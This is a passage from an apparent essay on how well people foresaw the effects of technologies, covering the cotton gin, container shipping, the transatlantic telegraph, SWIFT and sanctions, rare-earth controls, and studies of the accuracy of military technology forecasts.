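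Owners also whipped people who picked too little, so we can't separate the effect of better seed from that of harsher treatment using only records of pounds picked. Comparing regions helps a little. By 1840 the average picker gathered about 111 pounds a day in the newer states, where most of the breeders worked, but only 61 in the older states. Owners used the whip in both places, so seed explains the gap better than punishment does, although the soil in the newer states was also richer.

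The move to land in the newer states also accounted for about half of the rise in cotton produced per slave between 1800 and 1860. The other half came from improvement within each region. Olmstead and Rhode attribute 30 per cent of the growth in total output between 1840 and 1860 to a larger workforce and 21 per cent to higher output per worker within counties. The other 49 per cent came from workers moving between regions and from the way these changes reinforced one another. Most planters who wanted a saw gin had one by 1840, so its spread can explain little of this later growth.

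There may be no good way to say what percentage of the cotton boom was due to the gin. Suppose that a better gin and a better seed each double output, and together raise it from 100 bales to 400. Without the gin, output would have been 200, so the gin appears responsible for 200 of the 300 extra bales. By the same calculation, so does the seed, and the two shares add up to more than the whole increase. Mills, land, seed and gins all depended on one another in this way. The South probably needed some cheap way to clean short-staple cotton to expand as it did, but it is less clear that it needed Whitney's gin in particular.

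### What could Whitney have foreseen?

Whitney forecast that his device would bring a fiftyfold saving, which was too optimistic. He could also have foreseen many of its effects from three facts. British manufacturers had been mechanising one stage of textile production after another and wanted more raw cotton. Short-staple cotton would grow far inland. Planters used enslaved people to pick it, as Whitney could see on the plantation where he was staying. Together, these facts showed that cheaper cleaning would lead planters to want more land and more enslaved people, and would give them a greater financial interest in keeping slavery.

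Whitney could not have worked out the scale of the cotton gin's effects, because it depended on Burling's seeds, forty years of plant breeding and how much western land the United States would take. The claim that the gin caused the Civil War depends on even more, including several decades of politics in both North and South.

### A box for avoiding traffic

Malcom McLean, who started the container business, owned a large trucking company in North Carolina. Levinson (2017), in *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*, explains that in the early 1950s McLean worried that traffic jams delayed his drivers and raised his costs. He planned to drive trailers onto ships and send them up and down the Atlantic coast. Because the wheels would waste space, he decided to ship only the trailer bodies, which a crane could stack. In April 1956 a converted tanker left Newark, New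 Jersey, for Houston with 58 of these containers.

The container cut the cost of handling cargo in port, which was the most expensive part of the journey. A typical ocean-going ship of the 1950s carried about 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales, and dockers had to handle each one several times. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) quotes an early-1960s estimate that the ports accounted for 49 per cent of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy in France, and the ocean crossing for 24 per cent. Union rules that made employers hire more men than they needed had added to port costs. In New York, according to The New York Review of Books, a ton of cargo took almost 50 per cent longer to handle in 1956 than in 1950.

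In 1972 the consultants McKinsey measured what had changed in Britain and Europe after five years of containers.

| | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled per docker per hour | 1.7 tons | 30 tons |
| European ports loading ships for Australia | 11 | 3 |
| Insurance on imports, Australia–Europe route | £0.24 per ton | £0.04 per ton |

Insurance became cheaper because a locked shipping container is harder to rob than loose cargo. Before containers, New York dockers used to joke that they earned twenty dollars a day and all the Scotch they could carry home.

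Like the cleaners in the invented example, dockers lost work even though trade was growing. At McKinsey's rates, the amount of cargo would have had to grow almost eighteenfold to give the same number of men the same hours, but world trade grew only about sevenfold in real value between the early 1960s and 1990. Greenwald records in *The Political Economy of Containerization* that in New York and New Jersey, a ship that had needed hundreds of men, sometimes for weeks, in 1950 needed dozens for a few hours by 1975.

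### Ports and factories move

A container port needs fewer workers than an old port but far more land for cranes, containers and trucks. Most old ports were in city centres, where land was scarce and expensive. In 1960, more than 75 per cent of the cargo entering the New York area came ashore in Manhattan or Brooklyn, according to Orszag in *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization*. By 1970, almost two-thirds came through New Jersey. The city had rebuilt a group of Manhattan piers at great expense in 1963, but by the mid-1970s they were practically useless for freight, and they are now a sports complex. In Britain, London and Liverpool lost traffic to Tilbury and the small town of Felixstowe.

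*The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) found that the population of American counties within 100 kilometres of a container port grew by about 70 per cent more between 1950 and 2010 because of the port. Most of the gain was in places that had started with few people and little manufacturing. Companies may have built ports in places that were going to grow anyway, so the study used the depth of each harbour before containers to isolate the ports' effect. Container ships sit lower in the water and dredging is very expensive, so a very deep harbour made a container port cheaper to build, though the extra depth had been little use to older ships. Some of the newcomers must have left other counties, so the 70 per cent figure mainly measures where people moved rather than how much the whole country gained.

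Cheaper freight also let factories move. Suppose a dress costs $10 to make in New York and $7 to make far away, and freight from the distant factory costs $4. The New York dress is cheaper by a dollar. If freight falls to $1, the distant dress sells in New York for $8 and the local factory is in trouble, although nothing about it has changed. In *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975*, Levinson (2006) argues that cheap freight handling let manufacturers leave the cities, first for other parts of the United States and then for other countries, and that the effect on New York's economy was devastating. Motorways and cheap suburban land were also drawing factories out of old cities in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the container caused.

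### How much did trade grow?

In his 2006 history of the container, Levinson wrote that its importance to the world economy was impossible to quantify. Bernhofen and colleagues tried anyway, using trade between 157 countries from 1962 to 1990. They found the year each country first handled containers at a port or railway terminal, and counted two countries as connected once both had done so.

The first comparison was between pairs of countries that had connected and pairs that had not. Among 22 rich countries, trade in a typical product was 1,240 per cent higher fifteen years after a pair connected than it would otherwise have been. For all 157 countries the figure was 900 per cent. But in the full sample, trade between future adopters was already growing unusually fast before they had any containers, which suggests that growing trade also encouraged countries to build container ports. Among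 the rich countries, the main test found no such early growth, though some other tests found differences.

For the second comparison, Bernhofen and colleagues used German engineers' 1968 list of goods that would fit in a container. Connected countries increased their trade in these goods more than in other goods, by 17.4 per cent among the rich countries and 14.1 per cent worldwide. The researchers consider this comparison more likely to show cause and effect. A shock that made two countries trade more would distort it only if the shock favoured goods that fit in containers.

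The estimate may be too low, however, because the comparison misses any benefit that new terminals, railways and working practices brought to goods that did not fit in containers. Some goods listed as unsuitable for containers also later travelled in them. When the economists removed those goods, the estimate for rich countries rose to 85 per cent after ten years, but there were also signs that trade in the suitable goods had been growing faster before containers arrived.

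The large estimates of the container's effect on trade are more widely repeated than the warnings about them. Brooks and colleagues write that containerization "caused international trade to grow by more than 1,000 percent". Total world trade did not grow that much between the early 1960s and 1990, so this could be true only if trade would have shrunk without the container. The original estimate is an average over thousands of separate trade flows that counts tiny and huge flows equally, so it does not describe the world total. The container probably raised trade substantially, and the more believable estimates range from an increase of about 15 per cent to somewhat less than a doubling.

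### What people expected of the container

The dockers' unions made the best forecast. They expected containers to destroy thousands of jobs, and after repeated strikes they won payments for displaced workers in the early 1960s. They knew how many men it took to unload a ship, and anyone who watched a crane do the same work could estimate how many jobs would go. In 1959 the first purpose-built container crane could move 400 tons an hour, more than forty times as much as a gang of dockers could.

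Many people in the shipping industry thought containers would remain a niche product. Others expected them to succeed but misjudged the consequences. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz studied freight in the New York region. Bernhofen and colleagues, citing Levinson's book, report that he predicted containers would help the region's factories by letting them ship to the South more cheaply than their rivals in New England and the Midwest. He thought containers would not affect clothing, the region's largest manufacturing industry, because it was not "transport-sensitive".

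Chinitz understood that cheaper freight would let New York's factories sell further away, but he did not apply the same reasoning to distant factories selling in New York. A careful analyst could have done so in 1960 using only the information Chinitz had. Forecasters made a related mistake throughout the 1960s by assuming that trade would follow its existing trend while cargo gradually moved into containers. They left out the extra trade that lower costs would create. The need for more land was also foreseeable by 1963, when New York was rebuilding its piers. Levinson writes that city officials fought hard to keep the shipping lines, but the lines left for better sites in New Jersey.

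It would have been much harder to foresee how quickly Asian factories would benefit. That depended first on a common container standard, which took about ten years to negotiate and became possible after McLean let the whole industry use his patents for free. It also depended on the Vietnam War. In 1967 McLean won a contract to supply American troops there. The government paid for the round trip, so his ships could carry other cargo home, and he found customers in Japan. From 1968 Japanese manufacturers used his ships to export televisions and stereos to America in enormous numbers. An analyst in 1956 might have predicted that cheap freight would help distant factories with low costs, but could hardly have predicted that a war would make shipping space available for their goods.

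McLean was no better than anyone else at predicting the events his business depended on. "Almost everybody who was concerned with containerization" got something wrong at some point, Levinson told The New York Times in *The Container That Changed the World* (2006). Just before the 1973 oil crisis, McLean bought fast ships that burned a lot of fuel. He later ordered a dozen large, fuel-efficient ships for another company, United States Lines. Oil prices then collapsed, and the company went bankrupt in 1986.

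## How do trade networks become means of coercion?

Containers made trade cheaper and concentrated it in fewer ports. Shipping lines wanted fewer stops because every stop cost money. This concentration would also have helped a government that wanted to inspect or block the trade, since it would have had fewer ports to control.

Networks that carry messages and payments tend to concentrate even more. If ten banks send one another payment instructions over a separate line for each pair, they need 45 lines, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* banks. If they all connect to a central exchange, they need ten. For 11,000 banks, separate lines would number about 60 million, compared with 11,000 through an exchange. A newcomer will naturally join the exchange that everyone else uses, and even a better rival is of little use to its first customer. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue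 that such hubs are very hard to displace because many members would have to leave together.

Businesses build hubs to save money, and governments later find other uses for them. A state that controls a hub can watch the traffic, which the political scientists Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe all the others. It can also shut its opponents out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Control may be physical or legal, but the state also needs laws and agencies that allow it to use that control.

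### What people expected of the Atlantic cable

The first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic was laid between Ireland and Newfoundland in 1866, after almost ten years and four failed attempts (Steinwender, 2018, *Real Effects of Information Frictions*). The first cable snapped in 1857. The second, in 1858, carried messages too slowly for business and failed after three weeks, and the *Boston Courier* asked whether it had been a hoax.

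According to *The Transatlantic Telegraphs and the Class of 1866* (Müller, 2010), some of the people behind the transatlantic telegraph were mainly interested in trade, some were mainly interested in the technology, and some hoped for international goodwill.

The press made more specific forecasts. Two days after the cable opened, the *New York Evening Post* predicted that it would tend to equalise prices on both sides of the ocean and make trade less uncertain. The Nation's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Will Concentrate Money and Power*, written two months later, predicted large industrial combines run by managers. The magazine has since claimed that this future arrived "in every particular". It did arrive, but railways and much else also helped bring it about.

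*A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) is a book-length study of what contemporaries predicted about the cable and what they could have predicted. The forecast about prices is the easiest to check, because newspapers in both countries reported the cotton market daily.

### The cable and the price of cotton

Merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to the mills there. They had to guess its price on arrival, and before the transatlantic telegraph cable opened, their latest news of Liverpool prices was usually about ten days old. Steinwender collected prices, shipments and the age of the news for 604 working days, from a year before the cable opened to a year after. Both exchanges graded cotton the same way, so she could compare prices for the same quality, "middling American".

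| Daily average | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news from Liverpool (working days) | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Exports from New York to Liverpool (bales) | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35 per cent, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93 per cent. Exports also grew, because a merchant who hears late about a surge in demand ships too little. Late news of a slump doesn't cause an equal mistake in the other direction, since when the Liverpool price is very low it isn't worth shipping anything, whatever a merchant believes.

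Comparing these two years could easily mislead, because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the first began and cotton was much cheaper in the second. Merchants paid most transport costs by weight, so one would expect the gap to take up a larger share of the price as cotton got cheaper. Instead, it fell slightly, from 16 per cent of the New York price to 14. Steinwender also subtracted transport costs, allowed for the supply of cotton reaching New York, and left out about four weeks in 1866 when the threat of war between Austria and Prussia had made exporting unprofitable. With these adjustments, the average gap still fell by 0.91 pence.

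Her best evidence comes from variation within each year. Before the cable, the weather made some steamships faster than others, and the price gap between the two markets was steadier when the news was fresher. After the cable opened, it sometimes broke down for a few days, and prices in the two markets diverged again. Recovery from the Civil War can't explain either pattern.

To put a value on the cable, Steinwender used a standard formula from economics. Let *g* be the price gap that remains after transport costs. Each extra bale shipped raises the New York price by *s* and lowers the Liverpool price by *d*, so merchants would have to ship *g*/(*s* + *d*) more bales to close the gap. The first of those bales is worth *g* more in Liverpool than in New York and the last is worth nothing extra, which makes the average gain *g*/2. The total loss from not shipping them is therefore:

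Loss = *g*² / 2(*s* + *d*)

Because the gap is squared, an erratic gap causes a larger loss than a steady one with the same average. If *g* is 2 pence every day, its square averages 4. If *g* is zero on half the days and 4 pence on the others, it still averages 2 pence, but its square averages 8, so the loss doubles. Steinwender estimated *s* and *d* using the fact that merchants could not adjust the amount of cotton already at sea in response to the latest prices. She concluded that the cable was worth 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports, and that about three-quarters of this came from the steadier gap.

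The *Evening Post* was therefore right, at least about cotton. The 8 per cent figure doesn't necessarily apply to trade in general, because newspapers covered cotton more closely than any other commodity, and news may have mattered less for goods with less volatile markets.

### London becomes the hub

Western Union had been building a rival telegraph route overland through Alaska and Siberia, but abandoned it once the Atlantic cable worked in 1866. In CSIS's *How the Telegraph United America and Britain*, the historian David Hochfelder argues that this left Britain dominant in global telecommunications.

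John Pender, a former cotton merchant from Manchester, built most of the British network. By the First World War his group of companies owned two-thirds of British cables and two-fifths of the world's, which implies that about 60 per cent of the world's cables were British. Müller lists eight cable companies, one of them nominally French, that shared an address at 66 Old Broad Street, London. Investors readily funded new cables, but only if they trusted the people in charge, and they trusted veterans of the 1866 project. Several would-be competitors never got beyond the planning stage.

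Those who did lay cables had trouble staying independent. In 1875 the Siemens brothers laid one for the Direct United States Cable Company, whose articles of association forbade any working agreement with Pender's Anglo-American Telegraph Company. But until the late 1880s, Anglo-American forced every competitor on the North Atlantic into its pool. Canadians campaigned for more than two decades for a cable across the Pacific, against opponents who did not want Britain's colonies to communicate without going through London.

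American and British planners recognized the military value of communications networks before the First World War. During its war with Spain in 1898, the United States Navy relied on British cables to reach its ships in Asia. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay* records that two years later George Squier, an American signals officer, told the Naval War College that the war had shown the "dominating influence" of submarine cables on naval operations. He wanted Washington to have its own links to its new overseas possessions. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Nicholas Lambert, who found that before 1914 Britain made extensive plans to disrupt its enemies' economies through its control of communications.

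### 1914 and the Zimmermann telegram

On 5 August 1914, within hours of Britain's declaration of war, a British ship dragged up Germany's cables in the English Channel and cut them. Germany had been developing wireless partly to escape its dependence on British cables, but anyone with a suitable receiver could pick up a wireless message. Otherwise, Germany had to send its messages over a neutral country's cables.

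In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram to his ambassador in Washington, to be passed on to Mexico. Germany proposed an alliance if the United States entered the war, and offered to support Mexico's recovery of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The telegram travelled over an American diplomatic line that President Wilson had let Germany use for peace negotiations. The line ran through Britain, where naval codebreakers copied the message and deciphered enough of it to recognize its importance. American newspapers published it on 1 March, and the United States declared war on 6 April. The telegram was one reason for this, and another was that Germany had resumed sinking merchant ships without warning.

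The case shows how blocking and watching can work together. By cutting the German cables, Britain pushed German messages onto routes where it could read them.

The general international goodwill that people had hoped for had plainly not come about. Hochfelder does credit the cable with bringing Britain and the United States closer together. That may be true, but the two countries had already been at peace for half a century when it opened.

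### SWIFT

In the early 1970s, banks sent instructions for foreign payments by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its competitors feared becoming dependent on it, so in 1973 a group of American and European banks founded a cooperative, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT. They put its headquarters near Brussels to keep out of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT carries payment instructions but does not hold or move the money.

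Banks that set up SWIFT to avoid relying on one American company's network came to rely on SWIFT instead. A European decision meant to limit SWIFT's power helped it grow. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, which ran a banking business, the European Commission declared it a monopoly in 1997 and required it to follow an open-access policy. More institutions then joined and came to depend on it. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT.

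SWIFT's managers had some warning of what governments might want. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. Lenny Schrank, later its chief executive, recalled that this was when "we first began to think the unthinkable", though not yet about terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for the data. SWIFT was poorly placed to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. *The New York Times* revealed the secret programme in 2006. European politicians protested about privacy, but Farrell and Newman write that most governments quietly accepted the arrangement as long as the Americans shared what they found.

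The next step was to deny access to the network. In January 2012 a private American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran to pay for its nuclear programme. A Senate committee then backed a measure that would have let the government penalise SWIFT, and in March the European Union prohibited it from serving sanctioned Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". Iran made lifting the ban a priority in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

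In 2018, President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened new sanctions. European governments objected, but SWIFT cut off important Iranian banks again, saying that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. This suggests that the United States did not need European governments' support, although Farrell and Newman thought it would have struggled to act alone because SWIFT is mainly in Europe.

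America's power over dollar payments helps to explain how trade networks become means of coercion. When a Turkish company pays an Indian one in dollars, the money normally passes through accounts at American banks, which must obey American law. Almost every large bank in the world needs access to those accounts. Washington can therefore threaten to cut off a foreign bank that has no American branches over a transaction with no American buyer or seller.

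The United States has used its position in the internet far more to watch others than to block them. About 97 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic crosses roughly 300 cables, and American companies handle a very large share of the world's data. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said, "This is a home game for us." But American officials had few legal means of making companies cut off foreigners, and successive administrations believed that an open internet served the country's interests. The United States has blocked less online than in banking, which suggests that control of a hub is not enough by itself to lead a country to cut others off.

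### Ways around the hub

A threat to cut a country off gives it a reason to prepare. When Western politicians discussed removing Russia from SWIFT in 2014, the head of VTB, a large state bank, said removal would mean the countries were on the verge of war. President Putin warned that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", because other states would try to depend less on the dollar. Russia began building its own messaging system that year.

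The European Union disconnected seven Russian banks, including VTB, from SWIFT in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It spared Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, until June, and at first left Gazprombank connected, because European countries were still paying for Russian energy. Russian companies moved much of their trade into roubles and Chinese yuan, and banks used the Russian messaging system or a Chinese payment system that had opened in 2015. These alternatives kept a great deal of trade going but gave less protection against American control over access to dollars. In December 2023 the United States threatened penalties against foreign banks that served Russia's war industries, and during 2024 a number of Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia, even though no American bank was involved.

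European governments had even less success on behalf of Iran. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to settle trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. INSTEX could move money without American banks, but European exporters still had to consider whether a small Iranian order was worth the risk of losing their American customers.

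### How long does the power last?

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the theory of interdependence that Farrell and Newman criticise, expected lopsided networks to even out as new connections filled the gaps. In their view the world has several possible hubs, and a great power that seems to dominate them usually depends on others too. Farrell and Newman reply that the important networks have become more centralised over time. But they accept that users will stay only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that each use of a hub as a weapon adds to the drawbacks.

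The cases so far suggest that alternatives take much longer to build than a crisis lasts. The Canadians got their Pacific cable in 1902, 36 years after the Atlantic one. Russia had eight years' notice before 2022 and still needed China's help. A target's own efforts may matter less than those of the controlling state's allies. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2015 that America's position would be in most danger if its allies decided it was abusing its power. Farrell and Newman agree, because European countries already have or could create their own hubs. But INSTEX shows that they can create one and still fail to persuade companies to use it.

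China's controls on rare earths test the argument on physical goods. Rare earths are a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines around nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week in May. In October China announced wider rules, which covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, but suspended them after Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month.

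Rare earths are less clearly a network than SWIFT. A buyer of magnets does not care how many others use the same refinery, so a new refinery can win customers one at a time, whereas a new messaging system needs many members at once. Farrell and Newman make a similar point about oil, which has too many suppliers for any one country to control the market. On this reasoning, China's advantage should be easier to erode than America's, although a refinery takes years to build and China can cut prices to ruin a new competitor.

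Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths since 2010, when shipments stopped for about two months during a dispute over islands. It paid for a mining company in Australia to expand, built up stocks and found ways to use less of the metals. Over the next decade or so, China's share of Japan's supply fell from about 90 per cent to about 60. Japan was therefore less exposed, but still vulnerable, in January 2026, when China banned exports of dual-use goods, including some rare earths, to the Japanese armed forces and anyone who contributes to Japan's military strength.

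## How accurate have forecasts of new weapons been?

The *Evening Post* was right about cotton prices in 1866, and the dockers' unions were right about containers. These successes don't show how good people are at forecasting, because writers tend to quote the forecasts that came true and forget the rest. A fairer method is to collect many forecasts from one period and count the successes. Several researchers have done this for weapons and other technologies. They found that anywhere from 14 per cent to almost 90 per cent of forecasts came true, and much of the difference comes from how they counted.

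### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

The most favourable study is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) by Kott and Perconti, two senior officials of the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works from the 1990s that described the weapons of 2020 and used five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by an intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided". They left out vague statements, purely naval and air systems, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also removed hedges, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available by 2020".

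Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a version of the predicted technology that had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

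The mean score was 0.76.

| Type of technology | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The 38 forecasts in the first three rows, which are mainly about handling information, averaged 0.87. The 43 forecasts in the other rows, mainly about physical effects, averaged 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 200.

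By a more generous measure, Kott and Perconti found that 89 per cent of forecasts pointed to fields where research had advanced and was still going on. This is a poor test of accuracy, because a technology can attract research money for decades without producing a usable weapon.

Even the figure of 0.76 needs some care, because the list includes easy forecasts and forecasts that contradict each other. One easy forecast was that satellites and radar aircraft such as the American JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the Gulf War of 1991. Another was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. As for the contradictions, the novel had an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles, and their forecasts about lasers conflict in a similar way. These disagreements partly explain the low score for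 weapons for targets in direct view. All four statements are among the nine in that row, and at most two of the four could be entirely true, so the row would have scored only about 0.78 even if the other five had been completely correct.

The study scored forecasts on whether a device existed, not on who used it or what it did. One forecast was that front-line troops would use palm-sized drones to see several hundred yards ahead. By 2017 the Islamic State was using shop-bought drones to bomb Iraqi soldiers, but foreseeing or missing this would not have changed a forecaster's score.

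### Why other studies found lower accuracy

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade the forecasts. The grades ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or better (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45 passed. The experts gave very good grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and very poor grades to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles.

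Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers several readings of this remark and concludes that the pair were hugely overconfident. He also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to tell whether 45 per cent was a good result.

Albright sorted the list into nine fields, one of which was defence. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications came true, but in every other field fewer than about half did. This resembles the gap that Kott and Perconti found. Albright reasoned that in 1967 anyone could see that computers and communications were steadily getting better and cheaper, and the trend continued. Missile defence had no equally dependable trend.

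*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported far less encouraging results. About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more. To count as a success, the event had to happen within a margin either side of the predicted date equal to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. For a forecast made 20 years ahead, this allows six years either way, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020.

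Suppose that in 2000 somebody predicts five devices for 2020 (the arrival dates are invented).

| Device arrives | Within six years of 2020? | By 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | no | yes |
| 2009 | no | yes |
| 2012 | no | yes |
| 2017 | yes | yes |
| 2024 | yes | no |
| **Success rate** | **40 per cent** | **80 per cent** |

The same forecaster scores twice as well under Kott and Perconti's rule as under Fye's. Even someone who guesses without any knowledge scores better under it. If every device is equally likely to arrive in any of the 30 years after 2000, a person who predicts 2020 for all of them will be right 20 times in 30 by Kott and Perconti's rule and 13 times in 30 by Fye's.

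The rule doesn't explain why long forecasts did worse than short ones, because it allows them a larger error (six years either way for a 20-year forecast, but only 18 months for a five-year one). The samples also differed. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues discarded forecasts for more than 20 years ahead as outliers, while nearly all the forecasts in Kott and Perconti's sample were for at least 20 years ahead.

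Either rule can be suitable, depending on how the forecast will be used. A general who wants to know what an enemy might have by 2020 can use a forecast even if the weapon arrives in 2009, but a minister deciding when to build a defence against it needs a more accurate date. Fye and colleagues found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. If that holds for weapons, it would help explain why military experts scored well on a test that hardly measured timing.

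The 14 per cent figure may also be too low. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a later study by Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were still more accurate than uninformed guesses, and that no time frame was more accurate than another. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, looked for systematic evaluations of long-range forecasts and found only a few. It thought that all of them, including the studies by Albright, Fye, and Kott and Perconti, had serious limitations.

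### What the forecasters left out

Kott and Perconti did not count false negatives, which are things that happened but were not forecast. They call this a profound limitation, since a country can suffer as badly from a weapon it never thought of as from an expected one that fails to appear.

In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published a study for the Army called STAR21. It forecast technology about 15 years ahead and some research trends about 30 years ahead. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked senior Army scientists to grade the study, and the scientists gave it a C. Of the topics the scientists identified, STAR21's forecasts were about right for roughly a quarter and wrong for a similar share. About another quarter had progressed more slowly than forecast.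 STAR21 had missed just under a quarter entirely and had been too cautious about only a handful.

The missed topics included the World Wide Web, the spread of hand-held satellite navigation receivers, very small drones, and robots for dealing with roadside bombs. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that some of these appeared elsewhere in STAR21's volumes.

Excluding the missed topics, the share that was about right rises from a quarter to a third. That is still far below 0.76, possibly because STAR21 went into more technical detail, and a detailed forecast has more ways to be wrong. The share of misses is also imprecise, because nobody can list everything a study might have predicted, so the number of misses depends on what the graders happened to think of.

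The most serious omissions were in computing and communications, where the other studies found forecasters most accurate. Both findings can be true because a steady fall in the cost of computing makes it fairly safe to predict better versions of known devices but also makes possible many things that nobody has listed.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Expertise improved accuracy little, if at all. Predictions of a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

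### The bomber in the 1930s

British forecasts of air raids show that predictions of a weapon's effects can be badly wrong even when the weapon is already familiar. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated war planning, had an estimate that a 60-day German air offensive would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million.

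Planners expected roughly 600 tons of bombs a day, 36,000 tons in all, and 50 casualties per ton, a third of them fatal. The figure of 50 came from a small number of raids on London in 1917 and 1918. Over the whole First World War, German bombs had caused only about 16 casualties per ton in Britain.

| | Tons of bombs | People killed | Deaths per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, First World War | 300 | 1,400 | 5 |
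| British estimate, 1937 | 36,000 | 600,000 | 17 |
| Britain, Second World War | over 70,000 | 60,000 | under 1 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 1,700 | 80,000–100,000 | 47–59 |

Germany eventually dropped about twice the expected tonnage, counting flying bombs and rockets, but took nearly five years to do it and killed a tenth of the expected number. The planners' worst mistake was therefore to overestimate the deaths per ton. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists similarly warned the Ministry of Health to prepare for three to four million cases of panic and other nervous disorders in the first six months, but nothing like this happened.

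Fear of bombing led Britain to build shelters, set up a radar network and move about 1.5 million people out of the cities in September 1939. These measures must explain some of the difference between forecast and outcome. But many evacuees had gone home before the heavy raids began, and the measures would have had to prevent about 19 in every 20 deaths to explain the whole difference.

The forecasters of the 1930s were badly wrong about London in 1940, but not about how destructive bombing could become. As the last row of the table shows, American bombers killed people in Tokyo at about three times the rate that British planners had feared, by dropping incendiaries on a crowded city built largely of wood. Five months later, a single aircraft could destroy a city with an atomic bomb.

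### How many nuclear powers?

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He went on to imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

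At most six states had nuclear weapons in 1970, including Israel, which has never announced its arsenal. In 1975 the count was seven if it includes India, which had by then carried out its first test. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists ten states that have ever built nuclear weapons. Nine still have them, since South Africa gave its bombs up.

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of nuclear proliferation forecasts and found that most were far too pessimistic, with independent experts doing worse than the intelligence agencies. (He reports Kennedy's figure as 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but Kennedy meant the total.) With the lists Yusuf collected, readers can check which countries the forecasters named as well as how many.

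| Forecast | States named | Later built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | 8 | 4 (China, Israel, India, South Africa) |
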